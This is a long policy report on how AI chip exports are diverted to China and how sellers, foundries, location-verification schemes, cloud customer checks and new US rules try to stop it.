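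In mid-November 2025, NVIDIA sounded much less worried. It told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and that the US government, when asked, had said NVIDIA did not need to cut Megaspeed off. If the government said this before June, NVIDIA banned a customer it had been told it did not need to drop. If the government said it later, the ban looks less final than the company now describes.

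In that same month, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records obtained by Bloomberg and described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc 2026). NVIDIA says that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, that the ban still stands, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. The 17,544 processors seem unlikely to be replacement parts, and the price of about $45,000 each fits complete systems. Server makers that already had the chips, or had orders in progress, may have kept delivering. The imports alone would not prove a crime, because chips bound for Malaysia generally needed no license unless the buyer's parent was in a restricted country. But they would show that NVIDIA's ban did not stop its products from reaching Megaspeed.

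Bloomberg also compared NVIDIA's figures with other records. NVIDIA had given US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed bought through NVIDIA's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found it 50,000 short. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that NVIDIA's inspectors catalogued machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The two gaps may have the same cause, but the first suggests that NVIDIA did not know how many chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, while the second suggests that it could not find all the chips it knew about.

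In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it gave no number. It had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. NVIDIA declined to comment on that. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official NVIDIA Cloud Partner, which a customer could easily take as a sign of approval.

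NVIDIA has given different reasons for ending sales to Megaspeed. Huang cited resistance to inspections. Around August 2026, Teter told a White House official that NVIDIA had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives, according to a person familiar with the call. According to the government's chronology, NVIDIA ended the sales a month after investigators asked for its records. All three factors may have contributed, but only the resistance to inspections would mean that NVIDIA's own checks worked.

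Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with the Megaspeed executive, and NVIDIA's board has opened an investigation. The relationship matters for due diligence because it gave NVIDIA's chief executive a private interest in a customer that the company's lawyers were vetting. He denies passing her confidential information.

At the hearing, Huang gave up the company's long-standing position that no smuggling was taking place, but he kept to his account of Megaspeed, saying in his written statement that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone. He told senators he was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered that his earlier denials were not a lie. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto said she did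 not know whether she was looking at "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

Willful blindness counts as knowledge under US export law. By June 2025 NVIDIA had learned of a government investigation, received a request for records and met a customer who seemed to be hiding boxes. Those facts would have made it hard for NVIDIA to claim ignorance about any later sales, but it says it made none. For earlier sales, much depends on when its inspectors first met resistance and what it shipped between then and the ban, neither of which is public.

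### What the prosecutions show about sellers' checks

In November 2026 the Justice Department said that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The table summarizes four of the cases as the department described them. The owner of Hao Global has pleaded guilty. The Super Micro defendants had not stood trial by December 2026, so prosecutors' claims about them are still allegations.

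| Case | Value | Route | What the seller's checks showed | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York, charges in March and December 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers; prosecutors trace $510 million to China in April and May 2025 | Through Taiwan to a Southeast Asian buyer, then through brokers to China | Auditors saw replica servers in the buyer's warehouse | Commerce put a hold on shipments to the buyer before the charges |
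| Hao Global, Texas, announced December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | Intermediaries, false labels and false shipping papers | Buyers claimed that the chips were for permitted customers | Federal agents, who seized more than $50 million in chips and cash |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported; $3.9 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Little independent checking, since one defendant allegedly supplied the chips | Federal agents, who stopped two later shipments |
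| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars; one invoice for $28 million | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | The invoice from Super Micro listed a customer in Singapore | A US export control officer, who could not find that customer |

The Super Micro case is by far the largest, and the alleged organisers were insiders. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and director of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office. Prosecutors say the buyer could not store or use the number of servers it ordered. Super Micro's sales staff could have checked for this mismatch using the data-centre test in the Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance. According to the charges, senior people in sales instead pressed the compliance staff to let the shipments through.

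When the compliance staff asked to see the servers, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. Prosecutors say their helpers used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number labels on real machines so they could stick them on the fakes. The replicas were also used during a visit by a US export control officer. The real servers had already gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

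The December indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors say Shao used companies he owned to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They say one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant, and it said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating. But US law can hold a company responsible for what employees do and know in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. Super Micro could therefore have known about the conduct in the legal sense even if its compliance department was deceived.

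The smaller schemes needed much less effort. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal. In the Texas case, workers replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the chips as ordinary electrical parts. NVIDIA would not have seen most of this, because it happened after a distributor or reseller had handed over the goods. The first buyer's ownership and business history were easier to check.

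In a similar case in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. They allegedly lied to the suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, about who would finally receive the machines. The end-use promise gave prosecutors an offence to charge, but it did not help the suppliers discover the alleged deception, as the police investigation began with an anonymous tip.

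An inspection by NVIDIA does not rule out diversion. Epoch AI's list includes an order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, that a broker known as William arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to check that the equipment had been installed properly. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

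TSMC, a foundry, has more technical information about its product than any server maker, but it still made chips for Huawei, which it had been barred from supplying since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for clients, opened an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die.

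Sophgo said it had followed the law and had never done business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. In March 2025 CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC had the complete design file, so it could see that it was making a large AI chip, and it knew how many Sophgo had ordered. The design did not identify the final owner, and Sophgo had real AI products, which made the order plausible. Still, two million dies was a remarkable quantity for a little-known company affiliated with a maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, and TSMC could have asked which data centres were going to use them. An outside laboratory identified the final owner by examining one finished product under a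 microscope.

The US government responded in January 2025 with a due diligence rule for foundries. Until then, a foundry could largely rely on a customer's statement that its chip fell below the performance limits. Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with 16-nanometre technology or finer is a restricted chip for AI data centres. It can rebut the presumption in three ways:

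- The designer is on the US government's approved list, or qualifies as an authorised designer because its headquarters and parent company are in Taiwan or certain allied countries.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirms that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build circuits. (An H100 has 80 billion.)
- An approved packaging company confirms the transistor count.

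Foundries must also collect KYC information about some of their newer customers and report it to the government.

The rule for foundries and packagers reverses the incentive in the ordinary rules, because a foundry that asks no questions now needs a license. It also relies on transistor counts, which an engineer can check, so a false statement is easier to expose. It would probably have caught the Sophgo order, because Sophgo is a Chinese company and an Ascend-class chip far exceeds the transistor limit. It would do less against a front company in an allied country whose parent raises no suspicion, at least until that company had to apply for approval. Firms that assemble and sell servers still work under the ordinary rules.

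### Who usually finds out

Governments open most of the cases that reach court. They can demand records from several companies at once and send officers to an address. The ALX case depended on a visit in Singapore that a suspicious supplier could have made cheaply. But court cases are a skewed sample, since only a government can prosecute. There is usually no public record when a seller turns away a suspicious buyer, and companies that report their own violations to the Commerce Department do so in confidence. Sellers may therefore stop a good deal of diversion without the public knowing. NVIDIA says its compliance staff look for red flags in potential sales every day, but it has published no count of the orders it has refused.

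In the cases where the order of events is public, the sellers acted after someone else had. NVIDIA banned Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, and TSMC reported Sophgo's chips after a laboratory shared its findings with TSMC.

Journalists have revealed the most about the market inside China, where US officers have few ways to investigate. In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering restricted NVIDIA chips online and spoke to 25 of them. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips had entered China in about three months. Reporters could call sellers and ask for prices because the trade is legal in China and sellers need to advertise. It is much harder for reporters to detect a Chinese company that runs its own front company abroad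 and doesn't resell the chips.

Evidence of diversion rarely comes from the sellers' rivals. A server maker that loses an order to a front company may suspect something, but it usually has no documents. The closest thing to evidence from rivals comes from teardown firms, whose clients include chip companies studying their competitors. Teardowns can reveal diversion only when a diverted part ends up in a product that someone can buy.

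Employees and brokers know the most about diversion but have had little reason to report it. CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and allowing private citizens to sue violators on the government's behalf. It also suggested requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner, so that investigators could compare those records with customs data. The department's bureau that enforces the controls had only about $55 million a year for enforcement, while CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

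## Can a chip report where it is and what it is doing?

Inspectors, reporters and laboratories have found diverted chips one case at a time. Engineers have proposed a cheaper check that could cover every chip after its sale. A server contacts the chip over the network, and the reply shows whether the chip is genuine and roughly how far away it is. Recent AI chips already contain most of the necessary parts. But the check works only while a chip is switched on and connected, and it shows far more about where the chip is than about what it is doing.

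### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and software state. It depends on a pair of matching numbers, called keys, for each chip. The private key stays in a protected part of the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the public key in a certificate. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot forge one.

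An exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip measures its own firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, by reducing the code to a short digest that would change if anyone altered the code.
3. The chip signs the challenge and the measurements with its private key and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

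Without the random number, an owner could record one good reply and send it again for years.

In NVIDIA's version, a program on the server collects the signed evidence and sends it to the company's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA creates along with the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Other firms can run the check, but they still depend on NVIDIA. For example, Intel offers a verifier that customers can run on their own premises, but it gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

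Passing the attestation check means that a device with a genuine NVIDIA key responded after the challenge was sent and that its firmware was in an approved state. The signature does not cover the customer's programs or include the device's location.

### How delay limits distance

The time a chip takes to reply to a message can show where it is. Brass and Aarne proposed using this for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They rejected GPS because data centre walls block its signals, which are also easy to fake. Their method uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply itself, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

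No signal can beat the speed of light, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance between landmark and chip, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time. Light travels at about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre.

Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there times the chip's reply to a signal. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds (ms) at the speed of light and 26 ms in fibre. If the reply arrives after 3 ms, the chip is at most 450 km away, or 300 km if the signal went through fibre, so it can't be in Shenzhen. It could still be in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, is on the edge of the fibre limit.

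A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and an owner can add delay. Brass and Aarne found that a message took about 356 ms to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava and back, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China. A regulator would have to ask owners for a fast reply and investigate those who could not produce one.

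In Brass and Aarne's example, a Japanese company buys a chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, a message between it and the landmark takes 4.665 ms one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area includes both Tokyo and Shanghai, so the regulator learns only that it should look further.

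A verifier that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum cannot be fooled by an unusually fast connection. But this assumption makes the circles larger, and Brass and Aarne's experiments suggested that chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail to prove it more than half the time.

### What the tests have found

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that an approach from IAPS researchers has worked in a rudimentary form on NVIDIA's H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) provides better evidence on accuracy. Alpay and Alpay rented machines and tested whether network delay agreed with the declared location, and which of 11 decoy cities the delays would rule out.

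| Rented machine | Landmarks that gave usable timings | Tightest distance limit | Distance from declared site | Decoy cities ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine declared to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental scale only | 9 of 11 |
| V100, a chip from 2017 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200, a recent chip | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The differences arose because the B200 happened to have a measuring point nearby, which received a reply in 0.79 ms, and the V100 did not. The chips' ages were not the cause. In the Sofia test, the delays could not rule out Reykjavik. Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the measurers.

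Accuracy therefore depends on where the landmarks are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that it is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip is in the building named on a license. It also leaves little margin for error in places such as Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

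The network would be cheap. Later IAPS work estimates that 100 to 500 landmarks would be enough, at roughly $25,000 each a year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, which together is less than the hourly revenue of NVIDIA's data centre business.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built its own system, which it first presented as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 it announced optional software to help data centre operators find overheating or failing chips. It stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. This was a sensitive subject because Chinese officials had questioned the chips' security. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

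The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent sends. Some of the data describe the machine, including each chip's serial number, the server's name, its public and private internet addresses and its software versions. The agent also repeatedly sends telemetry: temperature, power draw, memory use, utilisation, traffic between chips and the share of time that the tensor cores (the circuits for AI arithmetic) are busy. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data and cannot change any settings. Customers can check this in the agent's source code, which NVIDIA has published.

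The data go to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views them on a dashboard. The service keeps them for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous data about faults across all its users. Attestation runs daily or on demand.

The dashboard can group machines by data centre or country, but the customer assigns those groups, so they are no better evidence than an end-use certificate. The independent evidence comes from a machine's internet address and from network delay. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that NVIDIA estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers, with about the same accuracy as an internet address lookup.

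Customers can switch the system off, because the agent is ordinary software on their own servers and they can revoke the digital tokens they use to enrol machines. That suits a maintenance tool, but a smuggler would not install it.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA said it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites.

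Some firms may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. He worried more about delays under the new US license rules for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The requirement should raise the total, but it covers only one group of buyers, and a neocloud could still sell half its servers and enrol the rest. NVIDIA would notice only if it compared the serial numbers of the chips that report with a complete list of the chips the customer had received, including those supplied through server makers. Bloomberg found a gap in NVIDIA's count of sales to Megaspeed,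 which suggests that NVIDIA may not have such a list.

The tool also gives NVIDIA more warning signs that it cannot safely ignore. If a customer's chips stop reporting soon after installation, and NVIDIA ships more without asking why, officials could argue that it disregarded a red flag.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering making location checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*), a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. In July the bill had not become law, but the Senate's annual defence policy bill was expected to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026),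 an article that Senator Banks's office reproduced.

The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. License holders would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and Commerce would study further security methods. The bill as introduced gave the department 180 days to act, while an amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year.

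The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and does not prescribe delay measurement. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Under a generous reading, exporters could therefore meet the requirement with paperwork much like the certifications they already supply.

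NVIDIA and other critics have warned about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the bill forbids them. But under the clause it quotes, the bill only may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Even so, a failed location check under the bill would lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, whereas Brass and Aarne had suggested that regulators might slow down or disable the chip.

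In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. Some critics argued that changing a chip's design takes two or three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes supporters who replied that the chips already contained the necessary key, so a firmware update would be enough, perhaps within six months. NVIDIA has since released attestation for its recent chips and says it will use the system to verify locations. This answers much of the feasibility objection, but it doesn't show how reliable the checks would be against a buyer who wants to cheat.

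### Offline chips, old chips and tampering

A chip cannot respond to a challenge while it is packed in a crate. Smugglers usually move chips between the first delivery and installation, so the check would miss the diversion while it was happening. But if a chip never checked in after its expected installation date, a regulator could start investigating from its serial number and last known buyer. An unsigned implementation plan that shares the IAPS paper's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would also require owners to report when they resell or retire chips, to explain legitimate failures to check in.

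Some chips stay offline permanently for legitimate reasons. Operators of sensitive data centres may cut them off from the internet, and many other operators use firewalls that block outside requests. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this conflict between remote reporting and good security among its unsolved research questions. Owners could accept site visits instead, which would work for a few hospitals or defence ministries but become expensive if many buyers asked to be exempt from remote reporting.

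Older chips are a larger gap. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data centre chips, but offers attestation only on the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, it collects telemetry without the signed proof. It does not support the A100, the type in the Florida smuggling case. The H100 prototype suggests that software could close part of this gap, but owners of chips already in China have no reason to install such an update.

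Tampering is the hardest problem. Someone who holds a chip can try to extract its key. If they succeed, a fast reply proves only that a device with the key is nearby. Well-funded attackers could also interfere with the network or with landmarks. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many inputs before selling it, and a verifier would later choose one of those inputs and compare the chip's response with the record. In tests on 24 rented H200s, the method matched 98.8% of single responses to the right chip, and all of them when it took the better of two runs.

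However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who could make the calculation finish 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to hide the 26 ms that a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their method is secure only if nobody can speed up or simulate the calculation, and they have not yet tested whether a chip's responses stay the same after transport or at different temperatures.

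Supporters mostly reply that the check can be useful even if it can be beaten. Brass and Aarne compare it to a spam filter. They expect it to deter companies that fear exposure, but only to make cheating more expensive for a state that doesn't mind being caught. Cheating would be harder if a central registry recorded where each chip should be, because the owner would have to keep faking that one location.

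Registries would also allow a check that needs no network. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that officials pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A few requests would add little work, because data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 chips). The check would work even for old and disconnected chips, provided that staff could recognise a replica or a swapped label.

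False alarms may limit the scheme more than attackers do. If Commerce checked a million chips a month and network faults made 0.1% of them look suspicious, it would get 1,000 alarms a month, about as many as the end-use checks it makes in a year. The implementation plan is to use the fastest of about 20 measurements and flag a chip only if the readings stay suspicious for hours or days. That should prevent false alarms from brief faults, but it will not prevent them at a data centre whose usual connection takes a long detour.

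### From location to use

A chip can be where its license requires while a forbidden user runs work on it from another country. Even a perfect location check would have passed every machine that Megaspeed kept in Malaysia and rented to Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as the easiest way for restricted buyers to avoid the controls on physical chips. The signed reply from a location check identifies only the chip, so finding the renter still depends on the cloud provider's records.

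With usage metering, a chip would count its own work, such as the operations it performed or the data it exchanged with other chips, and sign the total. An auditor could then add up the computing power a cluster had used without relying on the operator's bills, and check whether an operator that declared small experiments had run thousands of chips together for weeks. The total would not reveal the purpose of the work. Inferring the kind of work from such data is a separate problem called workload classification, which cloud providers also face, but with more detailed records.

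Fleet Intelligence already collects much of the data a usage meter would need, such as tensor core activity and traffic between chips. But NVIDIA describes the signature as covering the chip's integrity, while the usage readings arrive through software on the customer's server. Those readings are good enough for a customer monitoring its own machines, but much less reliable if the customer wants to mislead someone else. A trustworthy meter would need to sign its readings inside the chip and keep counting even if the owner tried to stop it.

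Researchers are still designing tools to verify what AI chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that a verifier can check the operator's account of what the cluster did. It lists several alternatives, including secure areas within the chip and small added components that monitor memory traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes today's tools as a patchwork and proposes combining them into one system, with attestation from each component, tamper-evident cameras and logs of who enters the building.

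*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify rules on data centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special-purpose hardware in the data centres. Meters would give no information about undeclared machines, a problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* treats as out of scope.

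## Can a cloud provider establish who its customers are?

A cloud provider can usually establish who signed a contract, who pays and, with more work, who owns the company that signed. It is much harder to find out who else uses the account. This matters because a Chinese company that cannot import an AI chip may be able to rent one in another country.

### What a check involves

Suppose a two-year-old Singapore company wants to rent 1,000 AI chips from a neocloud for a year. The neocloud has a commercial reason to check the company, because a tenant that stops paying would leave it with expensive idle machines. A careful provider would go further and copy most of its procedure from banks.

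The provider first checks the company's registration number and directors' names against Singapore's public register, and asks the person signing for a passport and proof of authority to sign. It then checks where the payment comes from. A transfer from the company's own account at an established bank is reassuring, partly because the bank has run its own checks. Money from an unrelated third party is a reason to ask more questions.

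Ownership usually takes longest to establish. The provider asks for a chart of shareholders and checks each link until it reaches the top. If a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns a customer in Singapore, and a firm in Shenzhen owns the holding company, the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese. But the public cannot look up shareholders in the Cayman Islands, so the provider may have only the customer's own documents as evidence of who owns the holding company.

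Software then checks the names of the company, its directors and its owners against sanctions lists and the Entity List. This takes seconds, but it can easily miss a match when a Chinese name has several spellings in Latin letters. A cloud provider also learns less from a clean result than a bank would, because US rules on advanced chips restrict every company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and the great majority of those companies are not on any list.

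In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply such companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. Liu (2026) reported that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to research each customer's corporate structure, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recommended identifying the parent company before shipment. A neocloud that buys chips will therefore face the same questions from its supplier that it asks its tenants.

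The rule on companies at least half-owned by listed firms is less settled. Commerce suspended it for one year and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

All these answers go out of date. The Singapore company could be independent in January and belong to the Shenzhen firm by June. A provider can rescreen names automatically every night, but it normally learns that a customer has been sold only if the customer reports it or the provider asks again.

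### Where the trail stops

In August 2024 Reuters found Chinese tender documents showing that universities and research institutes had obtained American cloud services through intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a Chinese company, so Amazon's direct customer may have been that company. The purchase was legal at the time. It was also small, enough to rent one eight-chip server for about five weeks at $4 a chip-hour.

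A provider can require its resellers to name their customers, but resellers have a commercial reason to refuse, because the provider could then approach those customers directly. The provider can also require resellers to run their own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but it then relies on checks it has not seen.

Subletting also hides who is using the chips, even when there is no acknowledged reseller. A tenant with 1,000 chips and work for only 600 can rent out the rest by the hour, and the provider will still see one account that pays on time. A contract can forbid this, but to enforce the ban the provider would have to notice signs such as logins from many unrelated places. Customers can cheaply disguise their location by routing traffic through a machine in another country.

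Shell companies are hard to detect because their papers are often genuine. A real register lists the company, a real person signs the contract, and a nominee (someone who holds shares on another's behalf) appears as the owner. The provider can look for staff, earlier customers and a source of money that fits the size of the order, but many honest start-ups would also do badly on these checks.

Sometimes a provider knows exactly who its customer is, but the law does not require it to refuse service. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 NVIDIA chips to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would have identified INF Tech correctly, but US law did not then stop Indosat from renting it the chips.

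### Two proposals modelled on banking

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the best-known scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They compared the role of cloud providers in computing to that of banks in finance. A large AI model needs so much computing that its developer must either own or rent many chips, and a provider can count the chips it rents out. Renting chips also gives a government finer control than selling them, because a provider can limit a customer's use or suspend access at any time, which a seller cannot do once a chip has been exported.

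Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as the technology changed so that it covered only the riskiest model development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also called for new government staff to run the scheme with industry, and for agreements with other countries, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting abroad.

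The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented machines on which customers run their own software, to identify all their foreign customers, however small. Providers would have collected names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and the internet addresses from which customers logged in. The proposal also required them to look for the people behind a company. Their foreign resellers had to run equivalent checks, and providers had to stop working with any that failed to. Providers had to report a customer's computing to Commerce only if a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

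The reseller clause addressed the weakness that the Shenzhen University purchase soon illustrated. The main practical objection was that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, including Americans who signed up in a few minutes with a payment card.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. President Trump signed one on foreign users of US cloud services in January 2021, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the duty to report model training. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The department returned to the problem in 2026, starting from the export of chips.

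### From "not an export" to a license

Until then, export law had mostly not covered cloud computing. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this to advisory opinions by BIS. In 2009 the bureau concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2014 it added that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of that software if they do not download it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "export", because the machine stays where it is and the customer receives only the results.

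These opinions were replies to questions from particular companies and came before the trade in rented AI chips. Their odd effect after 2022 was that a Chinese firm needed a license to receive one restricted chip in Shanghai but could generally use thousands of them in Johor without a license.

The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting BIS require licenses for remote access itself. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed a second version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In March the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and a later IAPS brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, still contained advice for that committee.

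The House text defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This phrase describes the foreign user's access, so it is unclear whose negligence would count. If the provider's negligence counted, failing to check a customer properly could be enough to meet the definition, which would be a stricter standard than the knowledge standard BIS applies to exporters.

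The versions also differ in which services they cover. The Senate text covers only IaaS. IAPS wants the committee to add managed platforms, where the provider runs the software and the customer supplies the data and settings, because a restricted company could switch to one and train the same model there. The House text is broad enough to cover finished software used over the internet, which may include access to AI models. The government has already intervened over such access. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut down access. IAPS doubts that existing law clearly lets BIS restrict the use of a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers.

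The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts exports of the chips themselves, which BIS undoubtedly can control. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

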